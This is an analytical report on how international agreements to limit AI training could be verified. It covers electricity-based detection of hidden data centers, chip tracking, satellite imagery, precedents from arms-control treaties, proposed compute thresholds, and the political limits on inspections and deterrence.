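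This comparison detects only stolen power. A secret data center that paid for its electricity would not create a difference between the meters, so the utility would have to notice the center's steady load instead.

It is much harder to find a site that shares a meter with a larger customer. Parshall assumes that the customer would need to use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips, since a larger addition would be noticeable. About 235,000 US sites meet that condition for 16 chips. The electricity data can't show which of them have hidden chips, so inspectors would have to visit a random selection. For a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site, they need to visit this share of the candidates:

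share to inspect = 1 − 0.05^(1/number of hidden sites)

The number of hidden sites depends on the size of the training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that the chips perform. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 131 of these small sites for two years. Inspectors would have to visit 2.3% of the candidates, or about 5,300 sites, in that time.

| Training run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections per year | Inspections per year, worst case |
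|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

The worst case allows for small sites hidden behind the meters of much larger customers. Larger training runs take fewer inspections to catch because they use more sites, so the hardest to catch is the smallest, with only 13 sites among 235,000 candidates. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a large government could afford most of these inspection programs.

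These figures assume that an inspector always recognizes hidden chips when they are present. If inspectors missed half of them, they would need to make roughly twice as many visits for most of these runs. The 95% chance also applies to the full two years that the training takes, so the discovery could come when the model is nearly finished. An inspection program could still deter a company from trying. By the rule that Parshall uses, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if:

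chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the expected gain is nine times the penalty, the chance of being caught has to reach 90% to deter a rational violator. A state that expected a decisive advantage from its model might accept an even higher risk of being caught.

The method also needs the cooperation of the state where the sites are. Parshall assumes that the grid data are trustworthy and leaves out sites that generate their own power. A government could use the method to police companies on its own territory. If the government were running the secret project, it could withhold or alter the data, and foreign inspectors would have no right to enter the buildings unless an agreement allowed it.

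### The limit set by chip records

Chip records can help put an upper limit on the size of a hidden data center, though they can't show where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten start with the 4.5 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI's data do not trace to a particular company. They expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of these. That million is a rough ceiling on hidden computing, since most of the remaining chips are probably in ordinary use at smaller companies.

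The ceiling is very high. A million chips as fast as the H100 would need about 1,300 MW for the servers alone, more than Epoch AI's estimate for New Carlisle, the largest data center it tracks. By Parshall's figures, 20,000 H100s take about two years to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. A million working just as efficiently could do it in about two weeks.

A single site of that size would be hard to hide, but the same chips could fill ten sites of 100,000 or a hundred sites of 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten say they cannot rule out hidden sites in this range, although they think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal. Their judgment rests on limited public evidence, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

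The ceiling could also be too low, because sales records show who bought a chip but not where it is. A company or state could hide chips that the records list under its name. The ceiling would be reliable only if the known owners declared their chips truthfully and inspectors counted them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking new chips from the factory, which would stop the hidden stock from growing. This is practical partly because fewer than 20 factories make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip were recorded, investigators would need to search only for those already in use when an agreement began. Those older chips would gradually wear out and become outdated, but for the first few years they could still be enough for a large training run.

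## Relying on satellites in an agreement to limit AI

States have relied on satellites to check compliance with treaties since 1972. In May of that year, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defenses, and the SALT I interim agreement, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither provided for inspections, and each side would check the other with its own "national technical means of verification". Both governments understood this phrase to include reconnaissance satellites, although neither text mentions them.

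The two texts have the same terms on verification. Each side could use its national technical means within international law, and promised not to interfere with the other side's. Each also promised not to impede verification by deliberate concealment, but neither had to change its existing construction practices.

That exception soon caused a dispute. In 1973 the United States began putting larger shelters over its Minuteman missile silos during upgrades. It said the shelters kept out the weather, but the Soviet Union complained that they hid the silos from its satellites. In 1977 the United States cut the shelters' size by almost half. The two governments handled such complaints in private, through a commission created by the ABM Treaty. An agreement on data centers would probably lead to similar disputes, because putting a roof on a building is ordinary practice and also hides the chips.

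### What made missiles countable

SALT I limited launchers, which satellites could count. A silo stays in one place, takes many months to build, resembles few other structures and holds one missile. Missile submarines came from a few shipyards. The agreement didn't limit spare missiles in storage, which satellites couldn't count. It also didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides added thousands of warheads over the following years.

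The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, used a counting rule for warheads. If a side had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. At two Soviet bases in Ukraine, missiles with one warhead and missiles with several were in silos that looked alike, so the two sides agreed to count them all as having several.

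A rule for data centers would need a similar assumption about what is under the roof. It would also have to define several things that were easier to define for missiles.

| What the rule must state | Missile treaties | Possible rule for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Unit that counts | Launchers | Megawatts of cooling capacity |
| Assumed contents | The most warheads tested on that type | The most efficient AI chips on sale |
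| Extent of one site | One silo | All of an operator's buildings within 10 km |
| Declarations | Numbers at first, later locations too | Location, cooling type and power capacity, before construction starts |
| Concealment | Existing building practices allowed | Roofs over chips allowed, covers over cooling units forbidden |

Assumptions about which chips a building contains would cause the most trouble. Under Epoch AI's projections for 2028, a rule that assumed every data center had the newest chips would count the first building at Google's Omaha site as having ten times its real capacity. The rule would also count ordinary data centers, which may have no AI chips. An owner who objected could invite inspectors to count the chips, so a strict rule might make states more willing to accept inspections.

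The START I treaty of 1991 went further by requiring each side, on request, to open the roofs of the garages for its mobile missile launchers and display the launchers outside, so that the other side's satellites could see them. The operator of a declared data center could similarly agree to shut it down for a night. Thermal satellite images would then show which cooling units belonged to the data center, but not the chips inside.

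### The role of satellites in the main proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for limiting AI or verifying limits. Six of them include satellites, and seven include a registry of chip locations. The proposals differ considerably in how much they rely on satellites.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) gives satellites the most prominent role. Five of the ten methods it describes need little or no cooperation from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The paper calls all five "national technical means", a broader use of the term than is usual in arms control. It suggests that a promise of non-interference, like the one in the START treaties, would make satellites more effective. It describes how a state might defeat satellites, for example by building underground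 or pumping the heat into a large body of water. Wasil and colleagues therefore treat the five methods as a starting point and expect more reliable results from inspections.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, gives satellites a smaller role. It proposes six "layers" of verification, each meant to be sufficient on its own if fully developed. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper lists satellite images among several "less robust" supplements to these layers.

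This ranking makes sense because they want states to be able to check which models, data and code a data center has used, and no satellite can do that. But they expect the technical layers to remain easy to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. Satellites already work, so they would matter more in an agreement that had to start soon.

The strictest proposal is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would move AI chips into monitored facilities with on-site inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. If monitoring could not give enough assurance, operators would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. The search for chips outside these facilities would use satellites, aircraft, electricity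 data and informants.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier paper by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, gives four reasons to prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. Distributed training lets many small sites work as one large one. Hidden sites may be hard to find. Chips are also more closely tied than buildings to AI development, which is what an agreement would regulate. Finally, few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three companies make the fast memory these processors need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

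Inspectors could track chips by visiting data centers, counting them and leaving cameras to make sure that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart also describe a remote method, in which a chip answers signals from servers around the world and the delay limits how far away it can be. Light in an optical fiber travels about 200,000 km per second. If the answer arrives after 5 thousandths of a second, the signal has spent at most half that time travelling each way:

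200,000 km per second × 0.0025 seconds = 500 km

The chip must therefore be within 500 km of that server, and several servers together can narrow down its position. The chip signs each answer with a secret key. If someone extracts the key, a device elsewhere can answer in the chip's place and make the chip appear to be there. The method therefore depends on tamper-resistant chips, and most existing chips would need to be replaced or given additional hardware.

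Another option is to monitor a site's gates. *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (Glaser and Niemeyer, 2021) describes how US and Soviet inspectors did this at two missile factories under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. They checked what went in and out but did not inspect the inside of the factory. At a data center, this would cover the deliveries that satellites usually miss, without giving inspectors access to a company's models.

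Satellites are still useful alongside chip tracking because they don't depend on records that the monitored state supplies. If a state declared 20,000 H100s at a site, analysts would expect roughly 30 MW of cooling. If they found 200 MW, they would have good reason to ask for an inspection. Archived images could also help establish which large buildings existed when an agreement began.

Satellites may be even more useful for finding secret chip factories. A state that could make its own chips would escape the tracking system, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that an undeclared factory would be larger and easier to detect than the data centers it supplied. They don't think anyone could build an undeclared factory for leading AI chips today.

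Existing chips that nobody declares remain a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden computing is the part of verification most likely to fail as limits become stricter. If it fails, inspectors can monitor only the computing that states declare.

### Which limits satellites could help enforce

Most proposals limit the number of operations used to train a model, which no satellite can measure. The comparison has to go through the number of chips and the time they run:

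time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice, and 40% is a common figure for training. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for training until recently. For 10,000 H100s, about the smallest number that satellites can reliably find, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes:

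10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in the four proposals that specify them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets its limit at 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, would ban runs above 10²⁷ and regulate those above 10²⁵. The table shows how quickly a barely visible site could reach each limit, and how few chips could reach it in a year.

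| Operations | Proposed rule | Time with 10,000 H100s | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Power, before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring (Scher and colleagues) | 42 minutes | 1 | 1 kW |
| 10²⁴ | Ban (Scher and colleagues) | 3 days | 80 | 80 kW |
| 10²⁵ | Ban (Al Ramiah and colleagues), licensing (Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre) | 29 days | 800 | 0.8 MW |
| 10²⁷ | Ban (Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre) | 8 years | 80,000 | 80 MW |

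Satellites could help enforce a limit of 10²⁷. A state that wanted to pass it within a year would need about 80 MW of computing, well above the 10 MW at which satellite searches become unreliable, though it could stay below that level at each site by splitting the chips among many sites. Satellites could help enforce a limit of 10²⁵ only against a violator in a hurry, since a patient one could use 800 chips in an ordinary-looking building. They could not come close to enforcing a limit of 10²⁴.

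Training in 8-bit arithmetic is up to twice as fast, so it could halve the time needed with a given number of chips, or the number of chips needed to finish in a given time. That would make the problem slightly worse but wouldn't change which limits satellites can help enforce.

Some proposals also limit the size of a cluster, a group of connected chips. Satellites are better suited to checking this limit than a limit on total operations, because a cluster's capacity depends on equipment that needs power and cooling, while the total depends on how that equipment has been used. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters that can perform more than 10¹⁹ operations per second, equal to the peak 16-bit speed of about 10,000 H100s. That is almost exactly the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, which would be easy to find unless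 someone hid or divided them. Both proposals also require a license for much smaller clusters, of about 100 H100s for Miotti and colleagues and 1,000 for Aguirre, which satellites could not help find.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts monitoring at 16 H100s, about 1/600 the size of the smallest cluster that satellites can find. The search for clusters would therefore depend almost entirely on inspectors, electricity records and informants. A cluster of 16 H100s would take five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is well below the size at which a single cluster would be dangerous. It is set that low partly because several clusters could work together.

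Even the limit that satellites can check most easily may soon become harder to check. If chips reach the 200 watts per H100-equivalent that Epoch AI projects for Google's newest building in 2028, 80,000 H100-equivalents will need only about 16 MW. Training methods are also improving, so a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today will take fewer later. Governments would then have to lower the limit to keep controlling the same models, and each reduction would make more of the possible violations too small for satellites to find.

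### Who has the images

The United States and China each have hundreds of satellites that can collect intelligence, while most other states have a few or none. In an agreement between those two, each could check the other. If many states joined, most would have to trust what one of the two told them. Both might be unwilling to publish their best images because that would reveal what their satellites can do.

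Commercial images partly solve this problem, because any state can buy the same picture and check the claim. Glaser and Niemeyer think commercial images are already sharp enough for nuclear monitoring, and that the important recent changes are more frequent images and wider access. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses commercial images to plan inspections and to check whether a state's declarations are complete and correct. An international agency for AI could do the same without owning a satellite.

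But companies sell images under government licenses, and governments have restricted access several times since 2025. In March 2025, the United States briefly suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images provided through a US government program. During the 2026 war with Iran, US companies began withholding images of the Middle East in April at the government's request (Kelevitch, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, 2026). Planet had resumed providing them by early July (SatNews, *Breaking Orbital Silence*, 2026).

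The European Union also delayed the release of its free Sentinel images of parts of the region by 24 hours. InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026) reports that the foreign ministers of all 27 member states agreed to this on July 13, after a US diplomatic request in May. In November, the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was pressing US companies to withhold sharp images of conflict zones, according to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that the government's reason was fear that Iran could use the images to target US troops.

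None of these restrictions concerned data centers. A 24-hour delay wouldn't matter for construction that takes a year or more, and the buildings would still be there after several months without images. The larger risk is that a government accused of breaking an agreement would stop its own companies from selling images of the site. Buyers could turn to companies in other countries, but those companies' governments may also have an interest in the dispute. An agreement could forbid its members to restrict images of data centers, extending the old rule against interference.

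The war also showed how outsiders can check images from a source they don't trust. Kelevitch describes how The Washington Post used 128 satellite images from Iranian state-affiliated media to document damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at US military sites. Its reporters compared 109 of them with free Sentinel-2 images of the same places. A similar comparison could confirm that a sharp image used as evidence in a dispute shows a real building. It couldn't confirm small details, such as the number of fans, because Sentinel-2 images don't show them.

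### Weapons against satellites

In late October 2026, China tested a weapon in orbit. A satellite called Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to three people cited by Reuters in *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). It's unclear whether the projectile hit the missile. The test was the first of its kind to be publicly known. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*, relay that it left no debris that would endanger other spacecraft.

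Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Pacific, confirmed on December 5 that China had used a weapon in space. *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America’s Top Commander* (Altman, 2026) reports that Paparo thinks China launched a missile to disguise the test, which leaves some doubt about whether the missile was the real target. The United States had disclosed in September that it too has weapons in orbit, and says it has also tested weapons in space.

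Two of Reuters' sources said that US officials see the Chinese weapon as a threat to American satellites, because an interceptor built to hit missiles could also target spacecraft. Analysts quoted by The Straits Times point out that a system able to strike anywhere on Earth would need thousands of interceptors. An attacker might need fewer to hit a reconnaissance satellite, because it follows a predictable orbit and the attacker could wait for it to come within range.

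Large constellations would survive the loss of a few small satellites, but the United States has only a few KH-11s. An attack on either would probably mean the agreement had already collapsed. In peacetime, quieter interference is a more likely problem, such as pointing a laser at a satellite's camera as it passes over a data center. The 1972 ABM Treaty forbade interference with satellites used for verification and banned interceptors based in space. But the United States left that treaty in 2002 and has never had one like it with China.

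### False accusations

Satellites can also lead states to accuse each other wrongly. In 1975 some US officials suspected that the Soviet Union was using lasers to blind American early-warning satellites, but the bright infrared light turned out to come from fires along broken gas pipelines. In 1998 US intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant in tunnels at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, North Korea let in a US team in May 1999, which found an unfinished and mostly empty tunnel complex.

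Inspections settled the question at Kumchang-ri, but inspectors can visit only a limited number of sites. Suppose a search for data centers leaves 100 unexplained buildings, one of which is an undeclared data center. As a precedent, Wasil and colleagues cite the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. At that rate, visiting all 100 would take five and a half years, while 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in a month.

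Other evidence can show which buildings to visit first. Each of the 100 buildings starts with a 1% chance of being the data center, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose that analysts then find a purchasing record for one building that is 20 times as likely for a hidden data center as for an ordinary building. The odds become 20 to 99:

20 ÷ (20 + 99) = 17%

A 17% chance is a good reason to request an inspection, but not to accuse a state publicly. An agreement would therefore need a way for states to ask about a building without accusing anyone, and clear consequences for refusing to answer. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

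### Deterrence by locating a rival's computing

Some researchers think states could restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to dominating others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could start with cyberattacks and might end with physical attacks on data centers. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also suggest building data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

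A rival must know where a project's computers are to attack them physically. Satellites can already show where the largest data centers are, and Epoch AI publishes many of the locations. But a rival would also need to know when the project was becoming dangerous, which satellites can't show. Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argues that states might rely on poor indicators, such as chips and data centers, and miss a sudden advance in methods. They might also mistake an ordinary project for a threat and attack it.

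The threat of attack could also make verification harder. A list of declared data centers would also be a list of targets, so a state that feared sabotage would have a reason to leave some sites off it or divide its computing among small ones. Missile silos were targets too, but both sides in the Cold War could accept the risk because their submarines remained hidden. A state that kept some of its computing hidden as a similar reserve would be breaking the agreement.

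### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China discussed AI at two summits in autumn 2026, but the published results don't mention verification. After the September summit, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. In November, President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to Voice of America, the US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

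If the two countries later agreed on limits, they could also use the incident channel for verification. Either could ask privately about an unexplained building, much as the American and Soviet governments used their commission to discuss the shelters over the Minuteman silos.
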